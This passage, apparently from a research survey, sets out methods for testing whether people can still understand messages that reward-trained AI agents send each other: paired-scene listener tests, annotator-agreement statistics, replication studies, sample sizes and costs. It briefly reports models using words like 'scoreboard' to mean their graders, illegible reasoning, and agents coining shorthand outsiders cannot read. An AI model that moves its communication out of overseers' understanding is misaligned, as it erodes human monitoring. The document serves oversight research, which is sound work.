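People can also miss ambiguity in a caption when the distractors are easy to rule out. In the cartoon game, random human captions succeeded 81% of the time on difficult pairs and 92% on easy ones. Kapur and colleagues found the same effect with their automatic ranking. When they compared the target with only three randomly chosen pictures, it almost always came first, with an average rank of 1.02 for the padded captions and 1.01 for the combined ones.

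Harder distractors will not expose every private convention, because a convention may add information to a message that people already understand well enough to act on. Suppose a speaker sends "the box with the red label" when the red box is full and "the red-labelled box" when it is empty. Both phrases are true and in good English, and raters who see the boxes will approve of them. Human listeners and the joint listener both choose the right box 100% of the time, so the listener gap is zero. But the partner also receives one extra bit of information in every message, and could use it later in ways that a person who read the exchange would not expect.

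"Mike has a hat" and the two phrases for the red box are the same kind of convention. People failed with the hat sentence only because the distractor happened to make the hidden detail necessary. If Mike had been bareheaded in the distractor, people would have found the target every time, regardless of what else the partner learned from the sentence.

### Paired scenes

A researcher can expose such a convention by making the hidden detail the only difference between the candidates. In the box example, the researcher would put two open boxes with red labels side by side, one full and one empty. "The box with the red label" describes both equally well, so people should split about evenly between them, while a partner that knows the convention will pick the full one.

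The researcher also has to make each box the target in turn, because a partner might prefer full boxes regardless of the message and would look very knowledgeable if the target were always full. The table shows the expected success rates for three kinds of listener.

| Listener | Full box is the target | Empty box is the target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who takes the words in their ordinary sense | 50% | 50% | 50% |
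| A partner that always prefers full boxes | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| A partner that knows the convention | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A partner can average above 50% only by getting the information from the message. A hundred such trials would usually be enough to detect a strong convention, since someone guessing would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time. The study by Newman and colleagues already includes 180 suitable pairs of colour sets, in which the candidates are the same but the target is switched. They used the pairs to produce false descriptions. A researcher testing for a private convention would instead look for messages that fit both targets equally well.

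For the cartoon scenes, the researcher would copy the target picture and change only the hat, from yellow to blue. People's choices have to be measured because they may not split evenly between the two pictures. Some people may pick the blue hat, reasoning that a speaker who meant the yellow one would have mentioned the colour. Others may pick whichever picture looks brighter. The important measure is how much better the partner does than people on the same pairs.

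This works only if the researcher has guessed the right detail, and the convention may concern something nobody would think of, such as the brightness of the picture. A more open search would start with messages where people are split and the partner is nearly always right. The researcher could then edit the target one feature at a time until the partner changes its choice. If recolouring the hat makes no difference but darkening the background does, the convention is about the background. People may not see a difference between the two versions, in which case they would fail because of their eyesight rather than the language. The partner's success would still show that the words carried the detail, provided each version was the target equally often.

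### Ordinary words in unusual senses

The cartoon agents were tiny, which leaves open whether anything similar happens in large language models that developers train on rewards. Changes in how often a model uses a word are easy to find. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT’s goblin problem* reports that OpenAI traced a sudden liking for creature metaphors to a reward for a "nerdy" personality. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. User complaints about the model's manner prompted the investigation, and a simple word count confirmed what a safety researcher had noticed. This was a change of style, since the word "goblin" kept its meaning.

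Words that are out of place also attract attention. *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, a forum discussion, notes odd uses of "marinade" and "illusions" in the published reasoning of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that some reward-trained models, including DeepSeek's R1, mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning and then gave a coherent answer. But *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 part of the experiment through a different hosting company and got an average illegibility score of 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original. Strange text can evidently come from how a model is run as well as how it was trained.

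A change in the meaning of an ordinary word is much harder to spot. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), found that during the reward training of the model o3, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly came to refer to whoever or whatever might be monitoring or grading the model. Specialists who were looking for this shift caught it, but only after extensive manual review.

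Agents can also develop such senses by talking to each other. ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí* (2026), a Czech report on research that The Guardian had covered, describes agents that worked together for several days. One wrote that a paper "ate three cold hands", which, according to the researchers, meant that three independent reviewers had checked it. Few outsiders would guess that meaning, but most would realise that they hadn't understood, so "cold hands" is less likely to mislead them than "scoreboard".

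Unfamiliar jargon or hard-to-process constructions could cause a low score in a listener test even when the message isn't in a private code and every word keeps its usual meaning. University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* discusses "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed English of coding agents, which often uses technical expressions like "gated on" and "load-bearing". Newcomers find it hard, but regular users learn to read it, much as they would any professional jargon. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse constructions that people are known to process slowly, such as nouns turned into verbs.

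Sullivan and Koller give the clearest small example of a changed reference. In one of their school mathematics problems, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 less a 30% discount. After reward training, a small Llama model wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100", took off the discount and correctly answered $70, although the problem doesn't include what John paid for the dog. A version of the model trained by imitation referred only to "the cost".

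A listener test that asked people for the final answer would miss this shift in meaning, because anyone who follows the arithmetic gets $70. A paired test would catch it. The researcher could write two short stories, one in which John buys a dog for $100 and one in which he pays $100 to have a dog groomed, and ask people which story the sentence "the cost of the dog is $100" belongs to. Most would surely choose the purchase, although the model was describing the grooming. One sentence can't show whether the model makes this error regularly or made it only once, so the test would have to cover many problems in which the price is for a service and not for the thing serviced.

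## What agreement between annotators shows and what it hides

Annotators, the people who judge messages in a study, often give different answers about the same message. Researchers usually report how much the annotators agreed as a sign that the results can be trusted. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement, distinguishes reliability from validity. Annotators are reliable if they apply a question consistently, and their answers are valid if they measure what the researcher wanted to know. Agreement is evidence only of reliability. In a listener test, disagreement may also be what the researcher is looking for.

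### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of messages for which two annotators gave the same answer. It suits answers that fall into categories, such as "meaning kept" and "drifted", and is easy to understand. Its weakness is that two annotators who answered without reading the messages would also agree some of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It applies when two annotators sort the same messages into categories:

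κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>),

where P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative if the annotators agree less than chance would predict. A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, covers three or more annotators, provided every message gets the same number of answers.

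Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>,

where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher decides how much each disagreement counts. For categories, any mismatch counts as 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, the researcher can square the difference, so that 4 against 5 counts as 1 and 1 against 5 counts as 16. Alpha also allows any number of annotators and missing answers, which makes it the natural choice when each of fifty raters sees only some of the messages.

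### Why rare drift gives a low kappa

Suppose two raters judge 100 messages and answer as follows.

| | Second rater: meaning kept | Second rater: drifted |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: meaning kept | 90 | 4 |
| First rater: drifted | 4 | 2 |

The two raters agree on 92 of 100 messages. Each said "meaning kept" 94 times and "drifted" 6 times, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.291. Alpha is almost the same, at 0.294.

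Kappa is low because both raters answered "meaning kept" for nearly every message. Two people who gave that answer 94% of the time without reading anything would agree on about 89 of the 100 messages. That leaves room for only 11 more agreements, and these raters reached about three of them. If half the messages had drifted and the raters had still disagreed on eight, four in each direction, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84.

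Statisticians call this mismatch the kappa paradox, and some prefer other corrections when one answer is rare. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.91 for the same table. A researcher could truthfully report 92%, 0.91 or 0.29, and readers would form very different impressions.

For drift, the low figure is more useful than the high ones, which mostly reflect the 90 messages that neither rater marked as drifted. When one rater marked a message as drifted, the other did so only two times in six, so these raters can't reliably identify which messages drifted. Kappa is also uncertain here, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.65. Publishing the table of answers is safest, because readers can then calculate the other figures themselves.

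### What disagreement means in each test

Two raters may disagree about "the box near the door" because one was careless or because they read the phrase differently. They may also have understood a vague question differently, with one taking "clear" to mean grammatical and the other taking it to mean sufficient to find the box. *We need to consider disagreement in evaluation* traces disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context, and notes that it is common even when a question has a single right answer.

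A researcher can partly separate these causes. Careless raters tend to contradict themselves when they judge the same messages again some weeks later. If the question is vague, rewording it should make the raters agree more. If raters judge consistently and still disagree after the rewording, they probably interpret the messages differently.

Careless listeners can also lower agreement, but when attentive listeners split between two candidates, the split shows that the message fits both. If ten people receive "the box near the door" and five open one box and five open the other, only 44% of the possible pairs of listeners agree. A researcher who discarded the message for low agreement would lose the evidence that it is ambiguous.

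The researcher should instead report how the choices were spread. Counts for each candidate are the simplest way. A single number for the spread is the entropy,

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of listeners who chose candidate i. It is 0 when everyone makes the same choice and 2 bits when listeners divide evenly among four candidates. The table shows four invented results for 20 listeners.

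| Choices: target, then three distractors | Success | Entropy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 2, 2, 2 | 70% | 1.36 bits | scattered mistakes or guesses |
| 14, 6, 0, 0 | 70% | 0.88 bits | the message also fits one distractor |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25% | 2 bits | the message does not help |
| 0, 20, 0, 0 | 0% | 0 bits | the message describes a distractor |

The first two messages have the same success rate, but only the second points to a particular ambiguity that a researcher could investigate. Entropy alone would be misleading because it is lowest for the message that led everyone to the wrong object. A unanimity rate, such as the 77.4% among three listeners in Wright and Suhr (2026), doesn't show how the choices divided on the messages where listeners disagreed.

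The researcher can check whether inattention is causing listeners to disagree by giving them human-written messages about the same candidates. If they agree on those messages and disagree only on the trained speaker's, the wording is the likely cause.

### What a majority vote measures

When listeners choose between two candidates and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three listeners is right 78% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right, 0.7³ = 0.343, plus the chance that exactly two are, 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. With eleven such listeners, the majority would be right 92% of the time.

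The 70% is the chance that one person will act correctly, and the 78% is the chance that a committee of three will. The higher figure doesn't mean that anyone understood the messages better. Someone who supervises an agent by reading its messages usually reads alone, so the 70% is the relevant figure.

Majority voting makes weak messages look worse. If each listener has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. If listeners' accuracy on a speaker's messages fell from 70% to 40% during reward training, the drop would be 30 points when measured by individual answers and 43 points when measured by majority vote.

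These conversions hold only if every message has the same success rate. Suppose instead that 40 messages in 100 are perfectly clear and 60 are as ambiguous as "the box near the door". Individual listeners would again succeed 70% of the time on average, but so would the majority, because a majority vote among people guessing between two boxes is right only half the time. A researcher who has only the majority results therefore can't work out the individual rate. With more than two candidates, the study also needs a rule for cases where three listeners choose three different objects.

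### When everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

If the agents have swapped "red" and "blue", every listener who receives "the box with the blue label" will open the blue box when the target is the red one. The listeners will agree perfectly even though they all chose the wrong box. Because the experimenter knows the target, the listener test still exposes the fault, provided the study reports success as well as agreement.

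Rating tests often have no such check. Raters who see the red box but not the blue one will all approve "the box near the door", and their agreement won't show that information is missing. If two raters approve all 100 messages, percentage agreement is 100% but kappa is undefined, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

Poor working conditions can also produce agreement. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Annotators in a hurry might judge only the grammar and find little to disagree about. Instructions that oversimplify the question have a similar effect. James recommends comparing annotators' answers with an outside reference. For drift, a researcher could mix in messages whose meaning has been deliberately changed and count how many the annotators catch.

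People can also make the same mistake when the instructions aren't at fault. In Levy and colleagues' study of AI reasoning, the answer that most participants favoured was usually wrong.

### The case against agreement as a goal

In *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018), Amidei, Piwek and Willis questioned the common view that higher agreement between annotators makes a human evaluation more valuable. They worked with programs that generate questions, and developed the argument further in *Agreement is overrated* (2019).

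Readers differ in education, background knowledge and preconceptions about language, so two people can reasonably disagree about whether a text is fluent or easy to understand. A researcher could train raters until these differences disappeared, but developers would then be building systems for an artificially uniform reader. When Amidei and colleagues wrote their own rating instructions, some disagreement remained no matter how often they revised them.

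They also surveyed 135 papers published from 2008 to 2018. Only 24 reported agreement, and nine of those used a measure that didn't suit the data. Among the papers that used Krippendorff's alpha, the average was 0.62. Krippendorff's own rule of thumb is to discard data below 0.67, so a strict reader would reject most of these evaluations. On another widely used scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial", which suggests how arbitrary the thresholds are.

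Amidei and colleagues proposed that researchers report correlation alongside agreement. Correlation measures whether raters put messages in a similar order, even if one is stricter than another. In one of their examples, three experts scored how accurately 5,822 sentences described pictures, on a scale from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.52, but Gamma, a correlation measure, was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the third tended to score higher than the second, and the second higher than the first. They differed much more in how generously they scored than in which descriptions they thought were better.

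The standard reply, which Amidei and colleagues quote from Krippendorff, is that correlation shows that one rater's scores can be predicted from another's, whereas agreement requires the scores to be the same. If one rater gives three messages 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect although they never agree. Which of these matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. If both raters score a speaker before and after reward training, a constant difference in strictness cancels out of the change in scores. But it would affect a count of drifted messages, because the stricter rater will count more of them.

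Gamma has a further weakness. It compares pairs of messages and ignores every pair that either rater scored equally:

γ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs that the raters put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. In the table of 100 messages above, C is 90 × 2 = 180 and D is 4 × 4 = 16, so Gamma is 0.84. On the scale that Amidei and colleagues used, this is a "very large" correlation, yet the raters agreed on only two of the ten messages that either of them had marked as drifted. The researchers do acknowledge that Gamma tends to run higher than other correlations, and they recommend using it with an agreement measure, not as a replacement.

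Their argument is more persuasive for some questions than for others. *Beyond correlation* (2024) likewise holds that the acceptable amount of variation depends on the task. People may legitimately differ over whether "the box near the door" sounds natural. Whether the phrase also fits the blue box is much less a matter of opinion, so disagreement is more likely to mean that an annotator didn't look.

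### Experts, novices and language backgrounds

Experts often agree more than novices do, especially in fields such as law, where they can apply specialised concepts consistently. Novices become more consistent with feedback and worked examples. But James warns that a uniform group of experts may share biases. In a drift test, people who have worked with an agent for months may all understand its habits of speech, so their agreement would be poor evidence that a newcomer could understand the agent's messages. The invented part names in the robot study by Ekpo and colleagues were an extreme case, since hardly any novices could use them.

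Agreement can also depend on who is on the panel, including their language background. In the trial that Amidei and colleagues ran while writing their instructions, three native speakers of English and four proficient non-native speakers judged ten questions. On fluency, the native speakers' kappa was below 0.4 because one of them was stricter than the other two, but their Gamma was perfect, compared with 0.27 for the non-native speakers. Ten questions with yes-or-no answers are far too few to show how native and non-native readers differ in general.

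Native speakers differ among themselves too. James cites research that found that what people label as hate speech in English varies widely between countries. The same can happen with plain descriptions. Suppose a speaker sends "the box on the first floor". A British listener will probably climb a flight of stairs and an American stay at street level. If ten people from each country take part, the pooled choices may divide evenly and look like guessing, although each group is unanimous. A majority vote would favour whichever group was larger. Researchers should therefore report each group's choices separately and recruit listeners who resemble the people who will read the messages.

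### What happened when researchers repeated human evaluations

Agreement between annotators in one study doesn't guarantee that a second group would reach the same conclusion. ReproHum, a project involving many laboratories, tests this by repeating published human evaluations of language systems. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, treat it as a basic requirement that a repeated evaluation support the same conclusions.

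Many studies can't be repeated. The ReproHum project examined 177 papers and found that only about 13% gave enough accessible information for a confident attempt (Arvan and Parde, 2025). *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) found flaws in every experiment selected for repetition, and recommends more piloting, better testing of code and registering the plan in advance.

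Two replication studies from 2025 are especially relevant to drift because both asked people whether a rewritten text had kept its meaning. Arvan and Parde repeated a comparison of four programs that paraphrase questions. Three crowdworkers judged each pair of paraphrases, choosing the one closer in meaning to the original question. Each program's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

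| Program | Original score | Repeated score |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58 | 57.0 |
| SEPARATOR | −6 | 1.4 |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −13.4 |
| DiPS | −39 | −45.0 |

The researchers got the same ranking even though they used a different recruitment platform. But Fleiss' kappa was 0.539, which would fail Krippendorff's threshold. This supports part of Amidei and colleagues' argument, since a group's average can be stable while its members often disagree about individual texts. Each program was compared with each rival 600 times, so much of the individual variation averaged out. A researcher who needed to know whether a particular paraphrase had changed the meaning would have had much less evidence.

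The other repeat, *ReproHum #0669-08* (Onderková, Lango and colleagues, 2025), failed to reproduce the results of a study of programs that rewrite sentences to sound more positive. Raters used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge how much of the original meaning remained, apart from the intended change in tone. The average across six sources fell from about 84 in the original study to 63 in the repeat. A program that had ranked first, with about 90, came last with 46, while sentences rewritten by people moved to the top. Alpha was only 0.10, and leaving out any single rater never raised it above 0.19, so one careless rater can't explain the low agreement.

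The repeat study used the same texts as the original but different raters. The original used professional annotators, who first rated ten practice examples and could ask questions, while the repeat used crowdworkers without this session. Onderková and colleagues suspect that the practice mattered, because it is hard to decide whether a sentence has kept its meaning when its tone is supposed to change. They also suggest that people may have come to expect more of AI since 2021. The original study didn't report agreement between its raters, so nobody can tell whether they found the task easier.

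In a drift study, a similar change of raters between the two rounds could produce a 21-point drop even if the messages had not changed.

The studies also differed in their programs, their texts and the training of their raters, so they don't establish that choosing between two texts works better than using a slider. The original scores were also much closer together in the failed case. Four of the six sources had been within 1.5 points of each other, so their order was unlikely to be reproduced. Asking people to compare texts doesn't always give reproducible results, either. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser asked people to compare the fluency of text from several systems and could not reproduce the original results. Their participants were more inclined than the original ones to prefer one of the responses.

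Failure to reproduce a result doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, note that identical experiments can give different results because they sampled different texts or people. Belz, Thomson and González Corbelle (2026) continued the effort to sort out these causes by organising ReproNLP'26, a sixth round of shared repeat studies. Reproducibility matters more now because, as *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) observes, researchers increasingly use human evaluations to check automatic judges. A judge that matched the original ratings of the positive sentences would have ranked one program first, while a judge that matched the repeated ratings would have ranked it last.

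## What human tests cost and how many judgements they need

Some human evaluations fail to reproduce because the researchers collected too few judgements. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that 69% of the rating studies presented at a language-technology conference in 2019 tested 100 items or fewer. With 100 independent judgements before training and 100 after, a researcher would usually detect a drop in a speaker's success rate from 90% to 75%, but would miss a drop from 90% to 85% about four times in five.

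### From a success rate to a sample size

The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing beside every score. For a success rate p from n independent judgements, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

If people succeed with 88% of 400 messages, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 85% to 91%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many judgements.

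Comparing two success rates takes more judgements, because both are uncertain. The number needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.8416)² × [ p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) ] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)².

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.8416 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

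| Success rates compared | Difference | Judgements needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 and 0.88 | 8 points | 177 |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 5 points | 683 |
| 0.92 and 0.88 | 4 points | 880 |

The first row is the final listener gap, and the last is the fall in people's success when Lazaridou and colleagues used only human captions. Their main test had 400 judgements per version, which is enough to establish the gap easily. But a test of that size would miss a real four-point fall slightly more than half the time.

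The joint listener is a program, so a researcher can run it for thousands of extra rounds at almost no cost. With the precise estimate of its success rate that this gives, about 130 human judgements would be enough to detect the eight-point gap.

A test that finds no significant drop doesn't prove that the speaker is unchanged. To rule out a five-point drop with the same error rates, a researcher would need about 566 judgements in each condition, even if the true success rate had stayed at exactly 90%.

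Ratings need large samples too. For tests in which people choose the better of two texts, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the approximation n ≈ 2.63/δ² for 90% power, where δ is the distance between the preference rate and one half. If raters prefer the message from before training 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the test needs about 731 comparisons. Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. But a preference of 56% among 50 people has a standard error of seven points, so a sample size based on the pilot could easily be far too small or far too large. It is safer to decide in advance how small a drop would matter and choose a sample large enough to detect it.

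### Why some judgements count for less

The formulas assume independent judgements. If ten people receive "the box near the door", their answers reveal nothing about the speaker's other messages.

Miller's formula for repeated answers to the same question also works for repeated listeners. If N messages go to K listeners each, the variance of the average success rate, which is the square of its standard error, is

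(V + S/K) / N,

where V is how much the chance of success varies from message to message, and S is the average variation between answers to the same message. Adding listeners reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes V 1/12 and S 1/6.

| How 400 judgements are spent | Standard error | Equivalent independent judgements |
|---|---|---|
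| 400 messages, one listener each | 2.5 points | 400 |
| 200 messages, two listeners each | 2.9 points | 300 |
| 40 messages, ten listeners each | 5.0 points | 100 |

The loss is smaller when messages are more alike, but it can also be larger. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The same problem occurs when a speaker describes one scene in several ways. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles it by keeping all paraphrases of a question together when estimating uncertainty.

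Repeated judgements by one person cause a different problem, because that person may prefer one speaker's style. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, simulated ratings of equally good summarising programs, using the variation they had found among real raters. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three judgements per summary. When the same three people did all the rating, a standard test reported a significant difference in about 40% of the studies, instead of the 5% it should have.

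Steen and Markert recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate how much people and documents differ and widen the uncertainty accordingly. They used one for ratings on a seven-point scale. In a listener test, where each answer is right or wrong, a similar model would be

log( p<sub>ij</sub> / (1 − p<sub>ij</sub>) ) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>T + a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>T + s<sub>j</sub> + c<sub>j</sub>T.

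Here p<sub>ij</sub> is the chance that listener i succeeds on scene j, and T is 0 for messages produced before reward training and 1 for messages produced after it. The term a<sub>i</sub> accounts for some listeners being better at the game, and s<sub>j</sub> accounts for some scenes being easier. The coefficient β<sub>1</sub> is the typical effect of training, and b<sub>i</sub> and c<sub>j</sub> allow that effect to differ between listeners and between scenes.

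The model can't make up for a shortage of people, because with three listeners it has only three examples to estimate listener variation from. Steen and Markert found that the chance of detecting a real difference fell sharply when few people took part, even with the total number of judgements unchanged. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) similarly found that taking raters' habits into account increased the budget needed for a significant result. On one set of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20.

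Steen and Markert found that the best way to compare speakers on a fixed budget is to give each person different documents and collect one judgement per summary. Most studies instead collect several judgements per summary. But a researcher studying individual messages still needs several listeners for each one.

### What studies have paid

Chen and colleagues paid 128 people £5 each to rate 240 texts and judge the references in them. The total was £640, or about £2.67 a text before fees. Eight people assessed each text, so a single assessment cost about 33p. The researchers had planned 30-minute sessions, but the average was 41 minutes because some participants tried to improve every expression and wrote long comments. Hourly pay therefore fell from the intended £10 to about £7.30. The £640 also excludes the cost of the researchers' time checking 10,600 written answers by hand.

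Clicking on a picture is far cheaper. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* paid $2 for a session of up to 40 trials, which took 6.1 minutes on average. A full session comes to about nine seconds and five cents a trial. Five of the trials used human descriptions to check attention, and the study excluded the 118 of 751 recruits who failed more than one. Allowing for the check trials and excluded sessions, each usable click cost about seven cents, plus fees and a 50-cent bonus for people who passed every check without revealing the text.

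At that rate, the 1,366 clicks needed to detect a drop from 90% to 85% would cost less than $100 in basic pay. Even if dependence between the answers tripled the number of clicks needed, pay would be about $300, which is affordable for a developer who can afford to train the speaker.

Acting on a message can take much longer. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, 37 people followed directions and spent about 50 seconds on each attempt, or roughly 164 hours in total. Each person made about 320 attempts, so the study's many judgements came from rather few independent judges.

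| Task | Kind of test | Time per judgement | Basic pay per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on the object described | listener | 9 seconds | 5 cents |
| Follow directions through a building | listener | 50 seconds | not reported |
| Judge references, rate a short text and suggest rewordings | rating, with extra tasks | 2.7 minutes | 33p |

Ratings are therefore not always cheaper. The third task is unusually demanding, and giving a short caption a single score would probably take about as long as a click. Cost depends mainly on how much a person has to read, inspect or do before answering. Once someone has followed a set of directions, asking for a rating as well adds only a few seconds, which is a good reason to collect both.

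The rating method also affects how much working time a test needs. Steen and Markert found that ranking summaries for coherence gave reliable results in less working time than scoring them. For repetition, scoring was more efficient. Most summaries had no repetition, so raters had to rank equally good texts. Scoring may also be more efficient for drift, since raters will often find no difference in drift between the messages they have to rank.

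Judgements that require training cost even more. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing language models for fairness, budgets 576 hours for 14,400 human judgements, at 25 judgements an hour. It also lists what to cut if that proves too much, in order: repeated answers, calibration samples, then the number of models. Those cuts would reduce the total to about 360 hours. Fixing the order beforehand prevents researchers from dropping whichever part turns out to be inconvenient.

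### Why one affordable test is not enough

A human test measures one version of a speaker, which may then be trained further. In the clicking study, each training run lasted 64,000 games, and the researchers saved the speaker every 2,000 games. Testing all 32 saved versions with 683 clicks each would have taken nearly 22,000 clicks per run. Instead, they picked the version that earned the most reward on held-out pictures when a model was the listener, and tested only that version with people.

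Reward can be a poor guide to which version to test. When the researchers removed the penalty for moving away from the speaker's original language, reward rose late in training while messages shrank to one or two word pieces and performance in the wider evaluation fell. A good result from a human test early in that run would soon have been out of date.

Finding rare drift also takes many judgements. In 0.78% of its messages, one speaker in the study sent bare picture coordinates, which its model listener could use but people could not. A sample of 100 messages would include no such messages 46% of the time, and it takes about 383 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Detecting the drift only from a drop in people's success rate from 90% to 89.2% would take nearly 23,000 judgements in each condition.

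A clean sample therefore sets only a rough upper limit on the drift rate. If n independent messages contain no drift, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. After 400 clean messages, drift could still affect up to 0.75% of the speaker's output, or 750 messages in 100,000.

Long exchanges between agents are also harder to judge, because a reader may need the earlier messages and some technical knowledge to understand the current one. At 25 judgements an hour, one person would need 4,000 hours to judge 100,000 messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dealt with more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

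Even a well-organised evaluation may have to leave material unread. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), judges checked whether cited passages supported the sentences in machine-written answers. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the judges read only the first so that they could cover more topics. Reading less of each exchange to cover more exchanges is usually the right choice for a drift test too, but judges who read only the opening messages would miss a convention that appears later.

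### Making the judgements go further

Developers can save most by testing only selected versions of the speaker. The obvious ones are the version from before reward training, the one they intend to release, and any that follow a sudden change in an easily measured property, such as message length. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can correct for this with Holm's procedure, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons. For 20 tests, the strictest threshold is 0.25%, and meeting it would take about 1,300 judgements in the earlier example instead of 683.

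A fair comparison uses the same scenes for both versions of the speaker, which also removes some of the noise. The researcher can compare the two results scene by scene, and Miller shows that the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between them. If the results correlate at 0.3, detecting a drop from 90% to 85% takes about 482 scenes instead of 683. No listener should see both messages for a scene, because the first would give clues about the second. Half the listeners can see the old message for one scene while the other half see the new one, and the two groups can swap for the next scene.

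Rare drift calls for oversampling, which means testing suspicious messages more often than they occur. Suppose an automatic check flags 500 of a speaker's 10,000 messages. A random sample of 400 would include only about 20 of them. The researcher could instead test 200 flagged messages and 200 others, with one listener each. Say that people fail on 60 of the flagged messages and 2 of the others. The raw failure rate is 15.5%, but this greatly exaggerates the problem because flagged messages make up half the sample and only 5% of the output. Weighting each group by its true share gives

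0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0245,

or about 2.5%.

The researcher now has 200 suspicious messages to study instead of 20. The estimate of the overall failure rate is only slightly more precise, with a standard error of 0.69 points compared with 0.77 for a random sample. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged messages. A convention that nobody suspected would also be in those messages, so a plan that tested only flagged messages could not find it.

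When nobody knows which kinds of scene cause trouble, a small first round can identify them, and the rest of the budget can go to those scenes. Lee found that this two-stage approach helps only if the differences are concentrated in a few types of item. That might be true of a speaker that has changed how it uses colour words. If the drift is spread thinly across all types, sampling each type in proportion to its frequency works about as well as any other plan.

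Researchers can also stop early if they sort items from most to least informative, as *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) proposes. Annotators then work down the list until the money runs out. The average over those items does not measure the speaker's ordinary success rate, because the researcher chose them for being unusual.

Stopping as soon as the results look convincing makes false alarms more likely. Someone who checks for significance at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first positive result, will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time when there is no drift. Using a threshold of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. With this stricter threshold, the test may need more judgements than a fixed plan when the drift is small, but it can end quickly when the drift is severe. If people's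 success rate fell from 90% to 50%, about 17 judgements in each condition would usually be enough to detect it.

Before relying on any of these plans, a researcher can try it on two batches of messages from the same unchanged speaker. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind. If repeated comparisons of such batches show drift much more than 5% of the time, the plan has a fault, such as treating related judgements as independent.

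## When models can stand in for human listeners and raters

People can't check every message that agents send, so researchers often use a model instead. A model listener acts on each message, for instance by picking a picture, and the researcher scores its choices as in any listener test. A model rater reads the message and scores it. Either is a useful stand-in only if its results match those people would have given, and in a test for drift they must match on drifted messages as well as ordinary ones.

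### Failing where people fail

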